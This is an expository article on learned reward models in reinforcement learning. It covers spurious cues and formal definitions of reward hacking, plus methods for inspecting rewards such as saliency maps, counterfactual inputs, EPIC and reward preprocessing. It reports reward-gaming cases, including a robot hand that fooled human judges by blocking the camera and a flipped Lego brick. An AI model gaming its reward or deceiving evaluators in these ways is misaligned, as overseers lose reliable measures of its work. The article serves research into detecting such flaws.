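# Learned reward functions that reward the wrong cue, and how interpretation exposes them

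## Learned rewards, spurious cues and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more. For many tasks nobody can write down the right reward, so engineers fit a reward model, also called a learned reward function, to data such as people's judgements about which of two attempts looks better. A reward model can be right on almost every example held back to test it and still depend on a feature that its designers never meant to reward. A program trained on it may then learn to produce that feature instead of doing the task well.

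OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case. The post announced *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which showed how to train a program from people's comparisons of short video clips. When the team trained a simulated robot to grasp objects this way, the robot moved its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping, and the people judging the clips could not tell the difference. The team then added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easy to estimate.

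In that case, people gave good marks to the wrong clips, and the reward model reproduced their mistake. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) cites the hand as an example of inaccurate human feedback, and lists poor generalisation by the reward model as a separate problem. A reward model that generalises poorly can give the wrong reward even when every human label is correct. This is harder to notice because there is no mistaken judgement to find.

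### Three ways to learn a reward

The program that acts is the agent. At each step it observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward $r_t$. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, written $\pi$. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives after two steps without reward adds 0.81 to the return. Most environments involve chance, so researchers compare policies by their expected return, $J(\pi)$, and training adjusts the policy to increase $J(\pi)$. The true reward is the one that expresses what the designer wants. In experiments the simulator usually supplies it, and researchers can hide it from the agent and use it afterwards to check the result.

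Regression is the most direct way to learn a reward. A person or a simulator assigns a number to each step of some recorded behaviour, and a neural network learns to predict that number. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained such networks on the true reward of simple games, using recordings of an expert policy. Such clean labels should give a more faithful reward than noisy human data would, so the faults found in the learned rewards are more significant.

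When there are demonstrations but no numerical rewards, a network can learn to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's. In this method, called adversarial imitation, the reward is the network's estimate of how closely the agent's behaviour at each moment resembles the demonstration.

Preferences need neither numbers nor a skilled demonstrator. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues a person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called a tie, or declined to compare them. To turn such choices into a reward, the team used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons. Write $\hat r(A)$ for the learned reward summed over all the steps of clip A. The model takes the probability that a person prefers A to B to be

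$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat r(A)}}{e^{\hat r(A)} + e^{\hat r(B)}}.$$

Suppose the network gives the three steps of clip A rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, a total of 2, and those of clip B 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, a total of 1. Then $P(A \succ B) = 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72)$, or about 0.73. If the person chooses A, the training penalty is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31. If the person chooses B, the penalty is 1.31, and training shifts the network to give A less reward and B more. Similarly, the gap in Elo points between two chess players gives the chance that one beats the other. Christiano and colleagues also allowed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes slip even when the difference is plain. This would lower the 0.73 to about 0.71.

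The formula depends only on the difference between the totals. Adding 10 to both leaves the probability at 0.73, so comparisons can never fix the absolute level of the reward. They also don't determine which features of a clip produced its total. If the clips that people prefer show a firm grasp and happen to have a brighter background, the network can fit the choices by rewarding the grasp, the brightness or both. The same ambiguity arises with regression and adversarial imitation.

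### Spurious cues

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts reward in the training data but is not what the designer wants rewarded. The standard example is a thought experiment in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), in which two identical networks learn to drive by copying a human. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other sees the same picture with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the recordings well, but only the network with the mask drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the network that can see it has learned to brake when the light is on, so it treats an effect of braking as its cause.

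De Haan and colleagues support the two-car thought experiment with measurements. They cite driving experiments by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where one network received the car's recent positions as well as the current view. It predicted held-out driving data better than a network without that history. When it drove, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely. In their own tests on the Atari game Pong, de Haan and colleagues printed the previous action on the screen as a small symbol. With the symbol, the copying network had a lower error on held-out data but also scored lower in play.

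The example so far involves a policy that copies a driver. Michaud and colleagues adapted it to learned rewards. In their version, an agent that learns a reward from driving data sees that the light is on whenever the human brakes, so it learns to assign positive reward to braking while the light is on. The human was braking for some other reason, such as a pedestrian. Michaud and colleagues say that a policy trained on this reward would likely be unsafe. They don't say how, but pressing the brake switches the light on, so the agent could collect reward by braking on an empty road.

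Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, describe the general case, in which the true reward depends on a feature $z_1$ and not on a feature $z_2$, but the two are strongly correlated in the data. Minimizing average error does little to stop a learner from using $z_2$. They built a small test in which an agent carries a glass of water across a grid towards a goal. The water ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, still water is a good sign of arrival, but the water would also settle if the agent stopped anywhere else. Each method's average score over five training runs depended mostly on how many runs learned to reward the spurious feature, and the same method could learn either the true reward or the spurious one.

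Testing on held-out examples does little to catch this, because those examples come from the same recordings and the light is on in them too. The correlation breaks down once the agent, rather than the human, chooses the actions and starts to produce situations that aren't in the recordings. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it encounters in use. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses the term reward misidentification for a learned reward that has low test error but produces a policy that does badly on the true reward.

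An intervention can show which feature matters. De Haan and colleagues suggest switching on the dashboard light by hand, which does not make the human driver brake. The equivalent test for a reward model is to change only the light in its input and see whether the reward changes. An input edited in this way is called a counterfactual input.

### Specification gaming and reward hacking

Once a reward is wrong, an agent may exploit the error. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the stated objective without achieving the intended outcome. In their example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and its designers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The arm turned the red brick upside down, which raised the underside without stacking the brick. By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 such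 cases. They add that whether gaming counts as a failure depends on the purpose. When researchers are testing a learning algorithm, finding a clever loophole is a sign that the algorithm works, but when they want the bricks stacked, the loophole is a fault in the reward.

Reward hacking is a neighbouring term that refers to two measured quantities: the reward the agent trains on goes up while the true reward goes down. The two often rise together for a while before the true reward collapses. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal condition. Take two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$, with expected returns $J_1$ and $J_2$, and a set of policies $\Pi$. The pair is hackable over $\Pi$ if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

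$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

So some change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

Their worked example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy, or substitute reward, that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks one set of rooms above another that is truly worth more. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot prefers a clean attic, truly worth 1, to a clean bedroom and kitchen, truly worth 2. Ignoring small differences between rooms can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for every room is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom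 together, truly worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

The main theorem is that this kind of safety almost never exists once the agent can choose freely among policies. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the discounted number of visits times the reward, so it is linear in the visit counts. Each policy is a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward function makes return increase in one fixed direction. If the directions for two rewards differ, some small step raises return under one and lowers it under the other. The exceptions are rewards that rank all the policies identically, and constant rewards, which give every policy the same return. The theorem requires only that $\Pi$ allow small steps in every direction, and Skalse and colleagues show that this still holds when only near-optimal policies are kept.

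They proved the opposite for a finite list of policies, where a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. The case of two policies shows why. If the true reward ranks one higher, any other reward that doesn't rank them equally either gives the same order or reverses it.

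Under a strict reading, then, nearly every learned reward is hackable, so the condition cannot separate a good reward model from a bad one. Skalse and colleagues concede that the condition may be too strict, because it counts policies that score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, even when training is very unlikely to produce them. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to learn to solve climate change. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable pair of rewards need not lead to hacking in practice. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which training led to hacking with five of nine hand-written proxy rewards.

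*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which depends only on where training would end up. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to what an experimenter can measure by training an agent on the learned reward and then scoring it on the true one.

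### Where the fault lies

Wrong labels explain the robot hand's behavior, but Christiano and colleagues also found that a model can learn the wrong reward from correct labels. In one set of tests, a program replaced the human judges and always chose the clip with the higher true reward, so every label was correct. When the team gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The early clips did not cover the kind of play that the agent later reached. Gathering new comparisons during training prevented this, and Christiano and colleagues concluded that people should give feedback throughout.

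An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct. The usual example is CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left, the coin lies at the far right, and collecting the coin is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels, where going right and getting the coin earned the same reward. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

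In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting; otherwise the failure is one of skill. In their example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following it despite repeated penalties that it could observe.

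Success rates alone can hide the problem. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent picked up the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the baseline agent's 55.50%. Better survival among the monsters and lava could explain the gap, since the agent did not seek out the coin and carried on past it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

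The boundary between a wrong reward and a wrong goal depends partly on what counts as the specification. Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment, and by that standard a game whose coin never moves is a poor specification. Shah and colleagues call a specification correct if the feedback during training is correct, and by that definition CoinRun's specification was correct. The narrower definition is more useful for diagnosis because it helps an engineer locate the fault. CoinRun gives reward only for collecting the coin, so studying the reward function would not explain why the agent runs past it. In the brake-light case, the mistake is in the reward, and reviewing the driving data would not reveal it.

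### Why inspect the reward itself

Researchers commonly judge a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. Michaud and colleagues object that a policy may perform badly either because the reward is wrong or because training failed to find a policy that earns it. It would also be better to discover a faulty reward before training an agent on it, and certainly before deploying that agent.

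In a simulator where the true reward is known, researchers can test whether bad behaviour comes from the learned reward or from poor policy training. Tien and colleagues train one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, then score both with the learned reward. If the policy trained on the learned reward behaves worse but scores higher, poor training cannot be the explanation. However, this check needs the true reward, and people learn rewards because they cannot write the true one down. Numerical measures of the distance between a learned reward and the true one have the same limitation. Without the true reward, the remaining option is to examine the learned reward directly to see which parts of its input it responds to.

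Michaud and colleagues give another reason to expect this to be feasible: an objective may be much simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. They borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. When a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he cannot predict the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport. If rewards are like the destination and policies are like the sequence of turns, a mistake in the reward should be easier to spot by examining the reward itself than by examining the policy trained on it.

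One objection is that human objectives are not simple. "Drive well" or "give a helpful answer" is much harder to specify than the name of an airport, and if such goals were simple, someone would have written the reward by hand. Michaud and colleagues also expect human objectives to be too complicated to describe manually, but they argue that the complexity of what people want should stay constant or rise slowly, while the complexity of agents could rise quickly as they become more capable. The advantage of interpreting the reward rather than the policy should therefore grow over time.

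The reply is reasonable about the objective, but an engineer has to inspect a neural network that approximates the objective. That network can be more complicated than the objective itself, and reward models may well grow along with the agents. Whether a reward model is easier to interpret than a policy has to be checked case by case.

Inspecting a learned reward also cannot replace testing the agent. Since learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, Skalse and colleagues recommend using reward learning to obtain a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment. A reward that looks odd may also be harmless. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states barely changes the numbers but can change the behaviour a good deal.

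## A gridworld reward that checks for a missing goal

Michaud and colleagues began with a gridworld, a simulated map made of square cells, that was small enough to check by eye. It was a greyscale image of 11 by 11 pixels containing an agent and a goal block. At the start of each run, the simulator placed the goal at random in either the top left or the bottom right, so the researchers called the environment CoinFlipGoal. The agent received a reward of 1 when it covered the goal and 0 otherwise.

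The reward model took an image from before a move ($s$) and one from after it ($s'$), and returned a number, $R(s,s')$. Michaud and colleagues fitted it by regression. Its outputs closely matched the true rewards on moves from CoinFlipGoal, so a held-out test from the same environment would have shown little error.

The simulator's own rule finds the goal blocks in $s$ and checks whether the agent covers one of them in $s'$. It needs the earlier image because the agent hides a goal when standing on it, so $s'$ alone doesn't show where the goal was.

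### Reading the gradient

To see which pixels the model used, Michaud and colleagues computed a gradient saliency map. Write $x_1, x_2, \dots$ for the pixels of both images, 242 in all. The gradient of the reward with respect to pixel $x_i$ tells how fast the output changes as that pixel gets brighter, and for a small change $\delta_i$ in each pixel

$$R(x+\delta) \approx R(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial R}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i.$$

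If the gradient at some pixel is $-2$, brightening that pixel by 0.1 lowers the reward by about 0.2. The map colours each pixel by the size of its gradient and drops the sign, so it shows that a pixel matters but not whether brightening it raises or lowers the reward.

The method suits gridworlds because each relevant feature occupies its own pixel. (For Atari games, where a feature spans many pixels, Michaud and colleagues blurred whole regions instead.) They also tried four other, more elaborate methods, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, but these performed poorly.

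In the maps for CoinFlipGoal, the gradients were far larger in $s'$ than in $s$. This surprised Michaud and colleagues, because a model that hardly depends on $s$ cannot be following the simulator's rule. They conjectured that the model had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere in $s'$ and 1 otherwise.

The conjectured rule works in CoinFlipGoal because there is only one goal and only the agent can hide it, so the goal is missing from $s'$ exactly when the agent is standing on it. Regression trains the model to predict the reward accurately, and a rule that needs one image is as accurate here as a rule that needs two.

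A gradient only describes the effect of small changes, though. Replacing a pixel completely, as happens when a block appears or disappears, could change the output a lot even if the pixel's gradient is almost zero. The map therefore gave good reason for a guess, but the guess still needed a separate test.

### Three edited moves

Michaud and colleagues then built counterfactual inputs by hand, choosing moves on which the true rule and the conjectured rule disagree.

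| Edited move | True reward | Conjectured rule | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | 1 | about 1 |
| Two goals, agent reaches one | 1 | 0 | about 0 |
| Many goals, agent reaches one | 1 | 0 | a large negative number |

The first two results match the conjecture and contradict the true rule. The third contradicts both, since the conjecture doesn't allow negative rewards. Michaud and colleagues therefore describe the model as giving negative reward for the presence of goals, rather than positive reward for their absence. Apparently it starts from about 1 and subtracts something for the goals it can see. The two descriptions predict the same reward on the training images, which never show more than one goal.

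The edited moves confirmed a guess and also showed how the model behaves outside its training data, which the saliency map could not do. However, a person has to think of the right edit first. Michaud and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and counterfactual inputs to test them, because counterfactual inputs take longer to build.

### A changed reward and an unchanged policy

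A reward this wrong ought to produce a bad agent somewhere. To find out, Michaud and colleagues made a second environment, TwoGoals, with a goal in both corners at once. The true reward was still 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. The learned reward, which had only ever seen CoinFlipGoal, now gave about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative values the rest of the time. (Had it subtracted 1 for every visible goal, the second figure would have been about $-1$, so it was not simply counting.)

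One agent trained on the true reward and another on the learned one, and both were scored on the true reward. They did almost equally well in both environments. The confidence intervals cover noise from the limited number of test episodes but not differences between training runs. Even so, there is good reason to expect this result.

Covering a goal still scored higher than not covering one. Suppose the slightly negative value was $-0.1$. The agent then loses 0.1 for each step it spends off a goal and stops losing reward when it reaches one, so the best plan is to reach a goal as quickly as possible, as it is under the true reward. On these two kinds of step, the learned reward equals the true reward multiplied by 0.1, minus 0.1.

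Michaud and colleagues remark that learned rewards can "get lucky" in this way, and they describe a world where this one would fail because it contains an object that deletes every goal block when the agent touches it. With no goals left, the learned reward would be about 1 on every remaining step, while the true reward stayed at 0. In TwoGoals, where covering a goal earned only about 0, touching that object would lead to far more learned reward than anything else on the map.

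They did not build this world, so the failure is a prediction, but it follows quite directly from the first edited move, which received a reward of about 1 with no goal present. Training an agent in TwoGoals and watching it would not have revealed the flaw in the reward.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) gives a simpler version of the same problem. A user ranks three outcomes A, B, C from best to worst, but the model learns the ranking A, C, B. As long as A is available, the agent goes to A and its behavior doesn't reveal the error. When A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

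### Why different rewards can produce the same policy

Rescaling is not the only change to a reward that leaves the best policy as it was. Potential shaping does too. It replaces a reward $R$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $a$ is the action, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Phi$, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. In slides on their paper, Gleave and colleagues describe shaping as "moving reward in time". Designers use shaping to give an agent some credit for progress before it finishes the task.

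An agent moves along a chain of three states, A, B and C. It starts at A and can stay put or move to a neighbouring state. Entering C gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and everything else gives 0. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. We shape this reward with the potentials $\Phi(A)=0$, $\Phi(B)=5$ and $\Phi(C)=0$.

| Move | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
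| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 | 4.5 |
| B to B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 | −0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 | −5 |
| B to C | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 | −4 |

An agent that walks straight to C or goes to B and stays there earns the same return as under the original reward, even though anyone reading the last column would conclude that the designer wanted the agent at B and out of C. Walking straight to C earns $4.5 + 0.9 \times (-4) = 0.9$. Going to B and staying there forever earns 4.5 on arrival and loses 0.5 on each later step, which comes to 0 after discounting.

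The potentials cancel because each state along the way counts once as a destination, with a plus sign, and once as a starting point, with a minus sign. Over $T$ steps, only the two ends remain:

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The first term vanishes when the episode goes on forever or ends in a state with zero potential, and the agent cannot change its starting state $s_0$, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. Gleave and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell, which also shows that any other addition to a reward will change the best policies for some reward and environment.

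Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step is harmless if episodes never end, because every policy gains the same amount, $c/(1-\gamma)$. It is a case of shaping, with a potential of $c/(\gamma-1)$ in every state. But Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, note that in episodes of finite length the final states must have a potential of zero, which rules out this constant potential.

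On the chain, where the agent can end the episode by entering C, adding 0.2 to the reward at every step changes the best policy. Walking to C now earns $0.2 + 0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.28$, but staying at A forever earns $0.2/(1-0.9) = 2$, so the best policy is never to finish. A negative constant has the opposite effect and can make it worthwhile to end an episode early, even with a bad outcome. If all episodes have the same length, the constant doesn't change the best policy, because every policy receives it equally often.

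This matters for rewards learned from preferences, because comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the reward's overall level. Someone inspecting such a reward can ignore its level if the task has a fixed length, but not if the agent can end the task early.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A useful comparison of rewards has to ignore the harmless differences and keep the others. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance to do this and named it Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first converts each reward to a standard form in which any potential shaping has cancelled out:

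$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. The three averages measure how rewarding it is to leave $s'$, to leave $s$, and to leave any state. A high potential at $s$ lowers the reward of every move out of $s$ by the same amount, so subtracting the average over those moves removes this effect.

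The shaped chain gives a numerical example of the cancellation. Give all nine ordered pairs of states equal weight, and let the original reward be 1 for every pair that ends in C. After shaping, the move from A to B has a reward of 4.5. The average shaped reward is $-3.17$ for pairs that start in B, 1.83 for pairs that start in A, and 0.17 overall. The standard form is therefore $4.5 + 0.9 \times (-3.17) - 1.83 - 0.9 \times 0.17$, or about $-0.33$. The original reward is 0 for this move and averages 0.33 from every starting state, so its standard form is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.33 - 0.33 - 0.9 \times 0.33$, which is also about $-0.33$.

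The second step computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of moves and turns it into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Correlation ignores scale and constant shifts, so the distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the damage. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the best policies for the two rewards. Then

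$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_1\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2),$$

where $\lVert R_1\rVert_2$ measures the size of the first reward and $K$ is large if the sample contains too few of the moves that the two policies make. The guarantee is loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and both $K$ and the size of the reward equal to 1, a distance of 0.01 still allows a loss of 1.6.

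They tested the distance in PointMaze, a task in which a simulated point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards by regression, from preferences and by two kinds of adversarial imitation, then trained new policies on each reward. They also built a deliberately misleading reward by hand, called Mirage. It matched the true reward everywhere except at a remote spot behind the wall, where it was higher than at the real goal. In the table, returns closer to zero are better, and the changed maze has its wall in a different position.

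| Reward | EPIC distance, random moves | EPIC distance, random and expert moves | True return, training maze | True return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00004 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Imitation, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Imitation, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
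| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance predicted which of the four learned rewards would train a good policy, even in the maze with the moved wall. The policies trained alongside the two imitation rewards did well in the training maze, with returns of about $-5$. It became clear how bad these rewards were only when a policy trained from scratch tried different moves.

The distance failed to detect Mirage when the sample came from random moves, which seldom reached the remote spot. Mirage was even harder to detect on expert moves alone, where the distance was 0.00005. The missing-goal reward would probably also go undetected if the sample came from CoinFlipGoal, since it agrees with the true reward on those moves.

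EPIC also needs a second reward to compare against, and the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. For such cases, Gleave and colleagues suggest training several models with different techniques and looking for clusters, on the grounds that a reward found by many methods is more likely to be correct. This is weak evidence against a spurious cue. If the methods share data that contains the cue, they may all learn it and form a cluster around the wrong reward.

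### Impossible moves and later distances

Another problem with the standard form is that its averages include moves the agent cannot make, such as the one from A to C in the chain. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that such moves never appear in a learned reward's training data, so it may give them arbitrary values. Their example is a home robot teleporting across a room.

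Wulfe and colleagues tested EPIC on Reacher, a simulated robot arm. When the sample came from random moves, EPIC put a preference-learned reward slightly closer to the true reward than a regressed one, at 0.165 against 0.182. But the policy trained on the preference-learned reward earned 32.8, while the one trained on the regressed reward earned 82.3. The team proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses a model of the environment to sample next states that are possible or nearly possible. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, at 0.064 for the preference-learned reward and 0.050 for the regressed one. It needs a good model of the environment as well as a reference reward, and it becomes sensitive to noise when all the moves available from a state have nearly the same reward.

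Gleave and colleagues had deliberately included impossible moves, because a move that is impossible in training, such as deleting a goal, may become possible in deployment. If the distance excludes such moves, it is more reliable in the training environment but can't detect the failure that Michaud and colleagues imagined. Including them makes the distance depend on whatever the network happens to output for them. The better choice depends on how much the environment is likely to change.

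*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) considers when two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment. They do so exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, by potential shaping and by moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, if a step has an even chance of ending in either of two cells, rewards of 1 and 0 are equivalent to 0.5 and 0.5. EPIC and DARD do not remove this last kind of difference.

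The STARC distances that Skalse and colleagues define are zero exactly when the two rankings agree, and they bound the worst possible loss from both above and below. EPIC bounds it only from above, and in a weaker sense. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with the actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding STARC distance. In Reacher, a continuous environment, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.9 when it should have been 0, although the estimates still put the five test rewards in the expected order.

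Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) address missing data in a more recent successor, *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*. They note that a 10 by 10 grid has at least 10,000 pairs of start and end states, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can move between fewer than 400 of those pairs. In an example with eight states, they shaped the same reward in 1,000 random ways and computed EPIC's standard form for one move, which should be the same every time. It was the same when every pair was sampled, but the results had a standard deviation of 2.84 with about a third of the pairs missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

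Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance adds more averages, chosen so that most use moves the sample is likely to contain. In their tests, it was more robust than EPIC and DARD when data were sparse. It still compares one reward with another, so it does not help someone who has only a single learned reward.

### Simplifying a reward before looking at it

Jenner and Gleave used the same mathematics for a different purpose, to make learned rewards easier to interpret. If many equivalent rewards lead to the same best policy, a person can look at the simplest one. Their method, reward preprocessing, searches for a potential that makes the learned reward $r$ easy to read, then plots the result.

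It represents the potential by a table or a small neural network $\Phi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ and runs gradient descent on a cost. One cost favours sparse rewards, where most moves give nothing:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi_\theta(s') - \Phi_\theta(s)\,\big|.$$

The other penalises jumps between the rewards of consecutive moves, so that a person can follow the trend over time. Each also has a version that uses $\log(1+|x|)$ in place of $|x|$. The method keeps the learned reward fixed and only needs to query it.

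The simplest version may not be the one a designer would have written. Across the four moves in the chain's table and the option of staying at A, the absolute values of the shaped rewards add up to 14, and those of the original rewards add up to 1. Applying potentials of 0.9 at A and 1 at B to the original reduces the total to 0.38. In this version, both correct moves give 0 and every other move gives a small penalty. This is one reason to follow Jenner and Gleave's advice to use several cost functions and show the user all the results.

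They first tried the method on 10 by 10 gridworlds whose rewards they had written and then disguised by shaping. One reward was 1 at a goal in the corner. They shaped it by the distance to the goal, by the negative of that distance, or at random. The shaped rewards were hard to read when plotted, but preprocessing recovered something close to the original each time. It worked similarly well on a reward for following a particular diagonal path.

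Learned rewards were much harder to interpret. For gridworld rewards trained on preferences, preprocessing made the goal somewhat easier to see, but the pictures were still very noisy. Rewards from adversarial imitation were further from the true reward, and shaping could not correct the difference. In mountain car, a standard control task, preprocessing made preference-learned rewards considerably simpler, though not clean.

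In mountain car, preprocessing completely removed linear shaping from the true reward, so Jenner and Gleave conclude that the noise it left in the learned rewards was probably real error. However, although equivalent rewards share a best policy, some are easier to learn from than others. An agent trained on the learned reward may therefore behave differently from one trained on the simplified version.

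Preprocessing's main advantage over the distances is that it needs no reference reward. But it needs a set of moves to plot and a person to judge the plot. If those moves came from CoinFlipGoal, the missing-goal reward would look perfect, because on those moves it is already as sparse as a reward can be. To expose the flaw, someone would still have to think of removing the goal.

### Contrasting two courses of action

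Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, tried to automate the search for revealing examples. They take a stretch of the agent's behaviour, rather than an image, and generate an alternative that starts in the same state but follows different actions. The explanation consists of both stretches and the average reward the model gives each. In their illustration, a car that drives straight gets 4 and a car that swerves gets 2, so a user might guess that the reward penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane.

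A user would learn very little from most alternatives, so the method scores each pair on six criteria and adds the scores with adjustable weights. It favours pairs with a large difference in reward, pairs whose two stretches are otherwise similar, and pairs unlike those already shown. It also favours starting states where the choice of action matters, alternatives that a policy trained on the reward would plausibly take, and short stretches. One algorithm uses tree search to find high-scoring pairs, trying many continuations from each state. A faster one departs from the original behaviour for a few steps and then follows the trained policy.

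The test used a gridworld in which an agent rescues people from a burning building. Wehner and colleagues used adversarial imitation to learn a reward from 1,000 expert runs, then generated explanations of that reward. In place of human users, they trained a neural network on 800 explanations, described by 46 hand-written features such as the average distance from an object. They then used the network to predict the learned reward on held-out explanations.

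The network learned most from explanations produced by the tree search, less from those produced by the quicker algorithm, and far less from randomly generated ones. Even so, the correlation between predicted and actual rewards was at most 0.60, so the predictions accounted for little more than a third of the variation at best. Weighting the difference in reward heavily was the choice most strongly associated with informative explanations.

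A network that learns from 800 examples and 46 features is a poor substitute for a person who looks at a few of them. Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that the explanations help people, and that they studied only one learned reward in one environment. The method needs no reference reward, but it requires a policy trained on the learned reward and a simulator that can return to earlier states.

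The simulator produces every alternative, so each one could really happen. Wehner and colleagues count this as a strength, and for most purposes it is. In CoinFlipGoal, however, it would stop the method from finding the fault, because no sequence of actions there removes a goal without covering it. If the environment contained the goal-deleting object, a path to it would produce a large difference in reward, and the search should pick it out.

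## An Atari reward that reads the score display

After the gridworld, Michaud and colleagues studied two Atari 2600 games. In Breakout the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and in Seaquest the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and collects divers. The true reward was 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise.

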